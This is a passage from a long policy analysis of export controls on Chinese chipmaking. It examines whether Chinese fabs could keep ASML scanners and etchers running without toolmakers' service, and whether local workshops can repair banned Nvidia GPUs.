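Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, reaches the opposite conclusion about servicing, arguing that China's own immersion machines are not yet ready for production and that continued American and allied servicing is speeding their progress. This fits the Select Committee's point that Chinese toolmakers learn from the fabs they supply, since foreign technicians keep those fabs in business. Servicing may therefore help the toolmakers, but withdrawing it may also help them by opening up the foreign machines for study, and nobody has measured either effect.

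### ASML's commercial interest

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. The revenue loss Dassen described would equal nearly three-quarters of those sales, so it probably includes lost sales of new machines. In 2024, when restrictions affected only a few of its machines in China, ASML claimed that an American ban on servicing would not hurt it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

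Fouquet's own statements have also varied in emphasis. In September 2024 he told an investors' conference in New York that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated". Sterling (2024) reports in *ASML CEO* that he also argued there that existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. One can believe both that partial controls slow a rival and that total denial spurs it on, but the argument then depends on the point at which tighter controls start to help the rival. A company that sells machines has an obvious reason to place that point just beyond the rules it already faces.

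None of this makes the argument wrong, and people without ASML's sales to protect have made similar ones. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), a commentary published shortly before the first broad controls, warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American firms and might have little effect on Chinese innovation. It recommended pushing the technological frontier forward instead. Chinese purchases help pay for the research that keeps ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron ahead, as Hindustan Times points out, so a ban that cuts their revenue may also narrow their lead.

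But later controls have had an effect. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have. If he is right, denying EUV machines has held Chinese fabs back for years, whatever it did to their motivation.

### Whether denial speeds self-sufficiency

Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. The main reply, from both CSIS and the Select Committee, is that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before other countries denied it much technology. CSIS traces the goal past the 2015 industrial plan to a 2006 national science plan. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad American controls.

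CSIS also looked at industries that foreign governments had not restricted. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without any American export controls on that equipment. Tesla helped build a network of Chinese suppliers that now sell to its competitors. Bernstein found that a chip technology's complexity predicted China's progress in it better than the severity of the controls did. Eight Chinese toolmakers increased their research spending very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

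But CSIS accepts the opponents' point that controls increased the desire for Chinese machines, while insisting that desire alone isn't enough to produce them. In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The following year the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, even though no significant American controls applied to it at the time. The project occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

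The YMTC case shows that the prospect of denial can push a company towards domestic suppliers, as Fouquet says. But if the prospect can do this, much of the push has already happened. Chinese chipmakers have watched the MATCH Act advance since April, and they would be reckless to rely on ASML for the next decade even if Congress dropped the bill.

More recent figures give the opponents more support. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CSIS's data stop in 2024, so its reply doesn't cover all of this rise. The increase is not conclusive, because subsidies would have raised the share even without the controls, and a share of all chipmaking equipment is weak evidence of progress in lithography, the hardest part.

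### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government objects on grounds of fairness and sovereignty as well as results. In July it denounced the American bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow. It has also threatened retaliation over the MATCH Act, according to a Reuters report cited in Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, published in the state-run Global Times on 3 December 2026, develops the argument by quoting Chinese academics, who accuse Washington of repeatedly violating free-trade principles and urge other countries to "safeguard an open, fair and stable global semiconductor supply chain". Xin Qiang of Fudan University warns that American rules reaching into other countries turn economic and technological cooperation "into a tool of geopolitical competition".

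The newspaper also claims in its headline that restrictions "only lead to stronger China". If Beijing fully believed this, it would have little reason to threaten retaliation. 王, whose commentary for Guancha is just as hostile to the controls, concedes that restricted companies may face higher costs in the short term but expects them to gain in the long run. That position is more credible, but it leaves open how long the short term lasts, which matters greatly to anyone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years.

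Part of Beijing's complaint is reasonable even if the controls work. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. According to Hindustan Times, China could not expand that production without new DUV machines, and the shortage would affect buyers everywhere. A ban aimed at military AI would therefore also harm people who have nothing to do with it.

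### Secrecy and willingness to negotiate

People who fear dangerous AI more than Chinese competition could also object that denial makes a country's computing harder to monitor, though this argument rests more on inference than on evidence. Through ordinary business, foreign suppliers learn things such as how many machines a fab has bought, how hard it runs them and who rents a data centre. Denial ends that business, so the suppliers stop learning these things. A government that expects further restrictions also has a reason to hide what it has, because any factory it reveals may be the next to face them. A government that has already lost everything others could withhold may see little to gain from accepting inspectors.

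Some facts fit this account. Huawei, one of the companies under the heaviest American restrictions, produces equipment for what CSIS calls a "secret network of chip manufacturers", and neither that equipment nor the research behind it appears in the industry's public figures. Rented computing raises a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that the cloud loophole, which BIS moved to close in November 2026, had supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. The foreign operators of those data centres could see who their customers were. If Chinese companies move the same work to data centres at home, foreigners can no longer see who is using the chips or switch them off. But closing the loophole would also deny China some computing, since it may not have enough chips to replace what it rented.

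But a state with plentiful foreign chips can also run a secret project, and would have more computing power for it. Trade doesn't guarantee openness either, since a customer can mislead its supplier. Scher and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of inspections, still include denial in their draft treaty to put pressure on countries that don't join.

The record on negotiation is also mixed. Trump's suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025 suggests that restrictions can get Beijing to negotiate, at least over commerce. It may also have taught Beijing to wait for concessions. ChinaTalk's guests discussed whether Xi Jinping would escalate or count on persuading Trump to loosen controls again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and describes a middle path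 as the most likely outcome. That path might do little to reduce China's computing or build trust.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters and opponents of denial disagree about values, but much of their quarrel turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- How long can a fab keep making advanced chips without its toolmakers? The Select Committee expected a full ban to stop production, and IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months. Fouquet expects the fabs to carry on.
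- Who would take over the servicing, and would the work teach them to build the machines?
- How soon could China make its own replacements, and how much sooner because of denial?
- If new supplies stopped, how quickly would the chips already installed wear out?
- Can foundries recognise a forbidden customer behind a front company, or will the orders get through?
- Does ending research ties slow a state's computing, or mainly cost other countries talent and knowledge of what its scientists are doing?
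- Will the Netherlands and Japan enforce rules that they consider an intrusion?
- How much computing could a government hide, and would denial shrink that amount or only make it harder to find?

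## Can chip factories run without the toolmakers' service?

No published account describes a working advanced fab that was cut off from all its toolmakers. The closest cases are a memory plant that lost its American suppliers while it was still starting up, and Chinese fabs that have gone without American service since 2022 but are still serviced by Dutch and Japanese engineers.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) lists maintenance, software updates and spare parts as at risk under the bill. A fab could replace some of these within weeks and others perhaps not at all, so its ability to keep running would depend on which ones it lost.

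### Looking after a scanner

Immersion lithography machines, called scanners, sweep a narrow band of light across the mask while the wafer moves beneath the lens. The type that Chinese fabs mostly bought in 2024 prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report that favours a servicing ban. Each wafer takes about a hundred exposures, so at full speed the machine has to position the wafer more than 600,000 times a day, each time to within a few nanometres.

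Engineers stop the machine on a schedule to clean the table, change filters and seals, check the water under the lens, and replace hoses and cables that flex with every movement. According to the American Enterprise Institute, specialised maintenance is needed about every six months. Smaller jobs come up all the time. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML's finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that the company had employees inside Chinese fabs, TrendForce reported.

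To calibrate a scanner, an engineer prints a test wafer and measures at many points how far the pattern landed from its intended place. Software turns the errors into corrections for the table, the lens and the focus, and the engineer repeats the test until the errors are small enough. Any repair that disturbs the table or the optics requires recalibration. Fabs also measure their production wafers and make small corrections themselves, so their staff already know part of the job.

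The light comes from a laser, housed in a separate cabinet, that sends electrical discharges through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The gas needs regular topping up, and the discharges slowly erode the electrodes. The chamber that holds them wears out after tens of billions of pulses. A laser firing 6,000 times a second for half of each day produces about 95 billion pulses a year, so a busy scanner may need a new chamber about once a year. The usual suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

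When a tool breaks, the engineer reads the error logs, works out which module has failed and replaces it with a new one. The broken module usually goes back to a factory for refurbishment. Even a good engineer cannot repair the tool unless the right module is in stock. Optics are the hardest parts to source because the German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* notes that ASML told investors it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a prolonged period.

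All of this work involves software. ASML's engineers use diagnostic programs that customers may not have, and some functions need a code from the manufacturer. Missing an update doesn't stop a scanner from working, but a fab without the diagnostic tools would take longer to find faults and might be unable to get the machine's control system to accept a replacement part.

### Looking after an etcher

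An etcher removes material from the wafer with plasma, a gas that an electric field has made highly reactive. The plasma also attacks the inside of the machine and leaves deposits on its walls. If the deposits flake off, they land on wafers and ruin chips.

Technicians therefore open the chamber after the plasma has run for a set number of hours. They remove the worn parts, including the ring that surrounds the wafer and the plate that distributes the gas, then clean the walls and fit replacements. After closing the chamber, they test it for leaks and run blank wafers through it until a thin, stable coating has formed inside. They then check that it etches at the right speed across the whole wafer and sheds few particles. Less often, they replace vacuum pumps, gas valves or the generators that power the plasma.

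Fab technicians commonly do the routine cleaning themselves, and companies in several countries make the rings and plates. Toolmakers' engineers handle difficult faults, software, and matching chambers so that a wafer can go through any of them. An etching machine usually has several chambers around a central robot, and a large fab has many such machines, so one bad chamber reduces output only slightly. A fab has far fewer scanners, and a wafer has to go through one for every patterned layer, so losing a scanner reduces output more.

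### Who could take over

| Task | Who else could do it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled cleaning and inspection of a scanner | The toolmaker's former local staff, subcontractors, fab technicians | Special tools and clean seals |
| Calibration of a scanner | Former local staff, with help from the fab's own engineers | Service software, especially after a major repair |
| Laser gas and chambers | Cymer or Gigaphoton if their governments allow it; the Chinese firm RSLaser | Chamber life and stability of a substitute |
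| Scanner tables, sensors and electronics | Dealers in used parts, makers of copied parts | Precision, and a limited supply of originals |
| Scanner lenses | Nobody at present, except by taking one from another machine | Making and aligning the glass |
| Scanner software | Local programmers, in part | Access codes and unpublished source code |
| Etcher cleaning, rings and plates | Fab technicians and many parts makers | Matching the results of different chambers |
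| Etcher pumps, valves and generators | Independent repairers, Chinese toolmakers | The most demanding parts |

ChinaTalk found that China would keep most of the toolmakers' engineers if the companies left. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers in China for work there, and subcontractors commonly supply more. These engineers could go on repairing the same machines for higher pay. However, ASML flies in specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for certain jobs, and in its job advertisements it requires candidates to be eligible under American rules for access to controlled technology. Local staff may therefore never have learned some of the hardest parts of the work.

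China has many of these staff because ASML has been delivering machines there since 1988. The company's head in China told TMTPost (2023) that nearly 1,400 of its lithography and measuring machines would be in place there by the end of that year. Most are older than the immersion scanners that matter for AI chips, but Chinese engineers have had decades of practice on them.

ChinaTalk expects parts to cause more trouble than labour. It names RSLaser as a possible replacement for the foreign laser suppliers and says unauthorised parts makers, often working from leaked designs, are "rampant" in the industry. It also thinks Chinese companies can already make etching and deposition machines at or near the standard that advanced chips need, though these may be slower and in short supply. A fab could therefore replace a broken Tokyo Electron etcher with a Chinese one, but it has no comparable option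 for a broken ASML scanner. ChinaTalk concludes that losing ASML's machines might stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

### What Dutch rules have allowed

The Netherlands has limited service in China without ending it. Its regulation, which CSIS translated in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, requires exporters to get licences for machines that use certain technology or exceed certain performance limits. Under the same system, ASML has needed licences to maintain the most advanced immersion scanners and supply spare parts for them.

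In April 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold before controls took effect that January, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Peter Wennink, then leaving as ASML's chief executive, said in an interview that spring, reported by Tom's Hardware, that ASML could service the restricted machines, "but not with U.S. content." So ASML already had some experience of keeping scanners running without American parts.

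Later that year the Dutch government seemed ready to go further. Bloomberg's sources expected it to let the maintenance and parts licences for ASML's best immersion machines lapse at the end of 2024, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*. In September the government also began requiring its own licences for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China blames US 'coercion' for new Dutch export controls*. ASML said this only meant applying for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. In *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*, Domino Theory thought ASML had a motive to play down the change, and expected Dutch control over servicing to hurt Chinese chipmakers.

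No general withdrawal of service followed. Van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026) reported in April that the Dutch still allowed servicing and repair in China. The same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complained in *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) that ASML was still servicing Chinese customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP has also listed servicing after sale among the gaps that let Chinese fabs maintain restricted machines.

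### Fujian Jinhua, 2018–19

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a memory-chip plant in south-east China. At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Within days, engineers from the American toolmakers left, and American prosecutors charged Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron. UMC, which was developing the manufacturing process, suspended its work on the project. By early 2019 Jinhua had largely stopped production, and it did not begin the mass production it had planned for that year.

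Jinhua lost much more than service, though supporters of denial can cite it as a fab that foreign engineers disabled by walking out. The listing also cut off its supply of American machines, parts and software, and UMC's withdrawal took away the people who were supposed to make the process work. Some of Jinhua's equipment was not yet in full use, so it had no established production for its own technicians to keep going. A new fab typically needs months of help from toolmakers before it makes good chips in quantity.

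The case is therefore good evidence that denial can stop a fab from starting. That is relevant to the uninstalled machines that Chinese companies have stockpiled, but much less so to SMIC, which has run immersion scanners for years and employs people who know them well. The criminal case doesn't help separate the causes either. UMC pleaded guilty to a reduced charge in 2020, and an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, years after the damage.

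### Without American engineers since 2022

American toolmakers suspended support at YMTC within days of the October 2022 rules, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Americans working for Chinese toolmakers also had to leave their jobs. The rules covered fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or denser DRAM.

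According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington acted before its allies because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because the administration wanted to show that it would accept costs itself before asking others to. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted sales of some machines, but ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing scanners, etchers and deposition machines in fabs known to make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk.

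The fabs kept running after the American engineers left. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, well beyond the limit that the controls were meant to enforce. But SMIC had already sold 7 nm chips in 2022, and keeping a process going is easier than developing one, so its later progress is stronger evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which means SMIC brought a more advanced process into production without the engineers.

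YMTC is a better test of whether etchers can run without the toolmakers' service. Flash memory with many layers depends heavily on etching very deep, narrow holes, which is a speciality of Lam Research. Four years after the American companies withdrew, YMTC had stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of further expansion, according to IO+. This suggests that at least some of its existing etchers still worked, because it would have little use for more scanners if they had all failed.

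Several things other than local skill could explain these results. ASML's engineers kept the scanners working, and Tokyo Electron's could service many of the machines around them. Chinese fabs had large stocks of American parts. BIS approved many of SMIC's licence applications, probably for its older production lines, and a company with both old and new lines can move parts between them. YMTC had been replacing American technology since 2019. Chinese toolmakers have also improved quickly, and American Affairs expects that by 2028 new Chinese fabs will be able to run with half their machines made domestically.

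The withdrawal of service may also have done damage that outsiders can't see. The House Select Committee found that China's advanced logic capacity, mostly at SMIC, had grown only a little since the controls began. Poor maintenance of American machines could be part of the reason, as could the lack of EUV scanners and the limits on buying new equipment. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm-class process may yield as few as one working chip in five, but multipatterning alone could account for much of that low yield.

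Even with these doubts, the record suggests that advanced fabs don't stop soon after a toolmaker leaves. They have kept running for four years without official American service on etching, deposition and inspection equipment, though nobody has yet tried running scanners without official service.

### Upgrades without ASML

Some Chinese fabs have gone beyond repairing their scanners and improved them without ASML's help, according to a December 2025 Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. ASML may do basic maintenance on these machines, but the rules restrict upgrades that would materially improve their performance. SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers have instead turned to independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists.

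These engineers reportedly fitted better wafer tables, optical elements, sensors and control systems to immersion scanners in ASML's Twinscan NXT series. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers operating close to the limits of what the rules allowed. The engineers mainly wanted to improve overlay, which is how accurately each printed layer lines up with those below it. Because a chip has dozens of layers, even a small improvement can save many wafers.

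The upgrades are some of the best evidence that Chinese fabs could manage without ASML, because anyone who can replace a scanner's wafer table and get the machine printing accurately again can probably do many ordinary repairs. The upgrades also show where the spare parts would come from, and Tom's Hardware describes the fabs as preparing for a ban on servicing.

But ASML was still maintaining scanners in China at the time, so a fab might have been able to get expert help if an upgrade failed. There are no public figures for how many machines the engineers upgraded, how many they damaged, or how long the improvements lasted.

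Chinese engineers supposedly took apart an older ASML scanner to copy it, couldn't put it back together properly, and called ASML, whose technicians soon saw what had happened. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* traces the story to the magazine The National Interest and notes that ASML has not confirmed it. Even if the story is true, one failed attempt to copy a machine is weak evidence of the abilities of engineers who maintain such machines every day.

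*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) makes a more serious case that owning a machine does not mean being able to maintain it. The paper is about EUV, and China has had no EUV machines for its engineers to learn on. The gap between owning a machine and being able to maintain it is probably much narrower for immersion scanners.

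### Where the short estimates come from

Predictions of rapid failure go back at least to 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's best scanners might become inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. ASML kept servicing machines in China, so the prediction was never tested.

The claim that scanners would fail or badly deteriorate within a year without service seems to have spread from a CNAS commentary of December 2025, *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*. According to TrendForce (2025), CNAS cited "sources" for a sharp decline of the fleet within a year and said that ASML maintains the machines about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute repeated the six-month figure the following spring, citing only CNAS. ChinaTalk attributes a stronger claim, that all the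 machines would be inoperable within a year, to "some experts" it does not name. These experts may have had independent knowledge or may have been repeating the same estimate.

IO+ gives no source for its figure of 12 to 18 months. It predicts only lower yields, which is compatible with Fouquet's claim that fabs would keep running. A fab whose yield fell from 40 to 30 per cent would still produce three-quarters as many working chips as before.

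A six-month service interval is also a poor guide to how long a machine will last. Manufacturers set such intervals to prevent trouble, and missing one usually raises the risk of faults. The interval is an even poorer guide if the customer can hire the engineer who did the last service. A proper estimate would require the failure rate of each important part, the number of spares in China and the share of faults that local staff can't fix. ASML must know a good deal about the failure rates, but it does not publish them.

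The estimates of about a year might still be right. People who work on scanners could have told CNAS about a part that wears out quickly and has no substitute. But the published estimates don't identify such a part, and their agreement with one another adds little evidence if they share a source.

### How a fleet would run down

A simple model shows what these estimates require. Suppose a country has 100 working scanners and loses all outside service. Each month, 2 per cent of the machines still working suffer a fault that needs a part nobody can supply, and local engineers fix everything else. After *t* months the number left is

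100 × (1 − 0.02)^*t*

which gives 78 after one year and 48 after three. The 2 per cent is an assumption chosen for illustration.

Now suppose that engineers strip each dead scanner for parts, and that these are enough for three later repairs. Only one in four serious faults then leaves a scanner dead, and the fleet loses only 0.5 per cent a month. The table gives the results for this fault rate and a higher one, assuming each working scanner produces as much as before.

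| Serious faults per month | Dead machines stripped for parts? | Output after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | No | 78 | 62 | 48 |
| 2% | Yes | 94 | 89 | 83 |
| 5% | No | 54 | 29 | 16 |
| 5% | Yes | 86 | 74 | 64 |

More than 17 per cent of the working scanners would have to suffer an unfixable fault every month for nine in ten to be dead within a year, even if fabs did not strip dead machines for parts. That rate seems very high for machines that fabs run around the clock.

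Stripping broken scanners for parts works best when different parts fail at random. If the same sensor fails in every scanner, none of them can supply a working replacement. The scanners also have to be similar models, and their owners have to share parts. China's scanners belong to competing companies, though the government could order them to cooperate.

Parts that wear out on a schedule would produce a different decline. Suppose each of the 100 scanners needs one new laser chamber a year, the country has 200 in store, and nobody can make more. Full output continues for two years, then falls to zero during the third as the last chambers wear out. Stripping idle machines for parts hardly helps, because their chambers are worn too. A collapse within one year is more plausible if the fabs have no stock of some part like this, so RSLaser's ability to make a good substitute could matter more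 than the skill of field engineers.

AI chip output also need not fall as fast as the number of scanners, because a government can choose which chips the remaining scanners print. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei was aiming for 1.6 million AI processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and one in five works, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. With repeated exposures, each wafer might pass through a scanner about 116 times, or 11.6 million passes a year in total. The institute's figures imply that each scanner can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, so five scanners could do the work at full speed, or ten at half speed, and China has imported more than 300.

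The real requirement would be higher, because only the more accurate scanners can print the finest layers, and the memory chips that go with each processor need scanners as well. Yield matters even more. If poor calibration meant only one die in twenty worked, the same output would take about forty scanners running at half speed, along with four times as many wafers, chemicals and hours on every other machine. China could probably still find forty scanners, but it would have to take them from making phone, car and memory chips. Unless every machine depends on one part that China cannot replace, a servicing ban would probably hurt those industries well before it stopped AI chip production.

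## Can installed AI chips be kept running without outside repair?

AI chips in a data centre need much less maintenance than the machines that made them. They don't drift out of calibration, so technicians mostly leave them alone until something fails. A restart or a spare part fixes many faults, and Chinese workshops have learned to repair banned Nvidia hardware without Nvidia's help. The number of chips a country would lose each year without outside help is harder to estimate, because operators publish how often faults interrupt their work but rarely how many chips they discard.

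### How chips and servers fail

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Each is packaged with its memory and mounted on a circuit board that also holds the components that regulate its power. Fast connections called NVLink carry data between the GPUs in a server, and network cards link the server to the rest of the cluster.

Memory faults are among the hardest for a workshop to repair. A GPU can correct an error in a single bit, but if two bits in the same piece of data are wrong, it can only detect the error, so it replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare row. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies faults on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Delta's engineers replace any GPU that repeatedly fails to find a spare row. To replace only the bad memory, a workshop would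 have to open the package and separate parts joined by thousands of microscopic contacts, which requires something close to a packaging plant.

Power faults are easier to repair. Heat wears out the voltage regulators on the board, and repeated warming and cooling cracks solder joints, but a skilled repairer can find the failed component and solder in a replacement. Technicians can swap power supplies and fans in the data centre itself. If the cooling fails, a GPU slows down or shuts off to prevent damage, so a prompt repair usually saves it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how its developers trained and ran an AI model, traces most of one group of server failures to power faults that the data centre provider quickly fixed.

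A faulty connection can be mistaken for a faulty chip. On Delta, a reset or restart cleared an NVLink error, although a bad connector or careless installation could bring it back. Most of the NVLink faults in the *Beam Model Technical Report* came from the switch chips that join the GPUs, and a workshop would need a replacement switch to fix those. Outside the server, technicians replace a failed cable, network card or optical transceiver by plugging in a new one. Chinese firms are among the world's largest makers of these transceivers.

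Some failures do no lasting damage. The least reliable part of Delta's GPUs was a small control processor that takes over tasks from the server's main processor. More than 99 per cent of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone restarted the server. In one case the GPU was out of use for 23 hours because the engineers let other jobs on the server finish before restarting it.

### Interruptions and lost chips

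In most large training runs, every GPU has to wait for all the others at each step, so one fault stops the whole run. Engineers then restart it from the last saved copy of the model. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

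Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused roughly half of these interruptions. If each of those faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its GPUs a year. The true loss was probably well below that, since a restart clears many GPU faults and one bad GPU can interrupt a run several times.

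Interruptions can be a misleading guide to how many servers are lost, as Meta's later figures show. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers. If each interruption had cost Meta a server, 57 per cent of the servers would have been gone within a year at that rate, but the job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training. Engineers traced the 37 interruptions caused by wrong numbers and silent calculation errors to seven servers.

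*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies about 55,000 incidents over three months at the Chinese technology company. Only 188 were GPU memory errors and another 76 were unavailable GPUs, together about half of one per cent of the total. Some broken chips may also be among the 20,000 incidents labelled "CUDA error", after Nvidia's programming software, because a bad chip and a programmer's mistake can produce the same message. When the engineers investigated 62 illegal memory accesses in their largest jobs, they attributed 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure.

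Automatic recovery from a failure doesn't show that the faulty machine works again. In one use of the Beam system, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. It may have done so by moving the work to working machines and leaving the faulty ones for a technician.

The studies differ on how reliable GPU memory is, which matters because memory faults are the ones local workshops are least able to fix. On Delta, GPU memory went more than thirty times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. In Meta's newer cluster, memory was the largest cause of interruptions, at 23 per cent, while faulty processors caused 7 per cent. Delta's figures come mainly from older GPUs that were idle about half the time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unreliable network links, reports that an H100 has memory errors about three times as often as its predecessor,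 the A100. Meta's figures are therefore probably the better guide for a state running H100s heavily.

The one measurement of how long GPUs last before they fail is old. It comes from a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats as a failure rate of roughly 30 per cent a year. Some failed much earlier than expected, and replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the early chips may have had a particular weakness. The rate is useful as a pessimistic case for modern chips.

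Frequent faults can also make a cluster less useful even when nearly all its chips still work. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. An ordinary restart takes 10 minutes at that size, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that the other groups could keep training while one recovered. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent. If ageing doubled the failure rate, a cluster using ordinary restarts would fail again before it had recovered, while one using their method would still spend about two-thirds of its time training. A state with old chips could therefore use software to make up for part of their unreliability.

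### China's repair workshops

In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China offering to repair banned Nvidia chips (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). They worked mostly on H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China before Nvidia launched them, so the chips had presumably been smuggled in. Buying, selling and repairing them is legal in China.

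One firm in Shenzhen had fixed Nvidia's gaming cards for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and had a room for 256 servers where it could test repaired chips in the conditions of a customer's data centre. Another Shenzhen firm said it could repair up to 200 a month for about a tenth of each GPU's original price. Replacement cost much more than repair. A new server with eight H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, cost more than a million yuan, or more than 125,000 yuan per GPU.

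The firms tested software, mended fans, diagnosed faults on circuit boards and in GPU memory, and replaced broken parts. Some of those parts come from dead hardware. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American computer-hardware outlet, found Chinese repairers salvaging components from the circuit boards of banned GPUs. Salvage works well for voltage regulators and connectors but much less well for an H100's memory, which is hard to move from one package to another. Workshops' experience with memory on gaming cards doesn't carry over, because those chips are soldered separately onto the board.

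People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. That implies that between a fifth and a half of a fleet needs repair each year, far more than the 9 per cent derived from Llama 3. But replacing a worn fan counts as a repair, and the chip would not necessarily have been lost without it.

These figures come from anonymous sources, including repairers with a reason to make their business sound large. The sources gave monthly maximums but no success rates. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but it has a reason to say so because it wants customers to buy through lawful channels. The workshops' customers evidently thought the repairs were worth paying for. It is less clear whether the same workshops can repair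 newer hardware. By mid-2025 Chinese demand was already moving to Nvidia's B200, and experience with the H100 only partly prepares repairers to work on it.

### What the manufacturer still controls

Nvidia normally replaces defective GPUs under a three-year warranty, but it can't legally do this for restricted products in China. It also controls the supply of genuine replacement boards. A workshop that can't repair a GPU package has to get a working one from another owner, a smuggler or a broken server.

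Withdrawing software support would have a slower effect. The driver, which lets the server's operating system use the GPU, doesn't stop working when Nvidia stops updating it. Operators can keep using an old driver with the AI software that runs on it. They would miss security fixes and improvements, and eventually new AI software would require a newer driver. But Nvidia publishes ordinary drivers on its website, and it would be hard to stop a determined government from getting them. Nvidia sells licences for some features, such as dividing a GPU between several virtual machines, but training a large model doesn't require those features.

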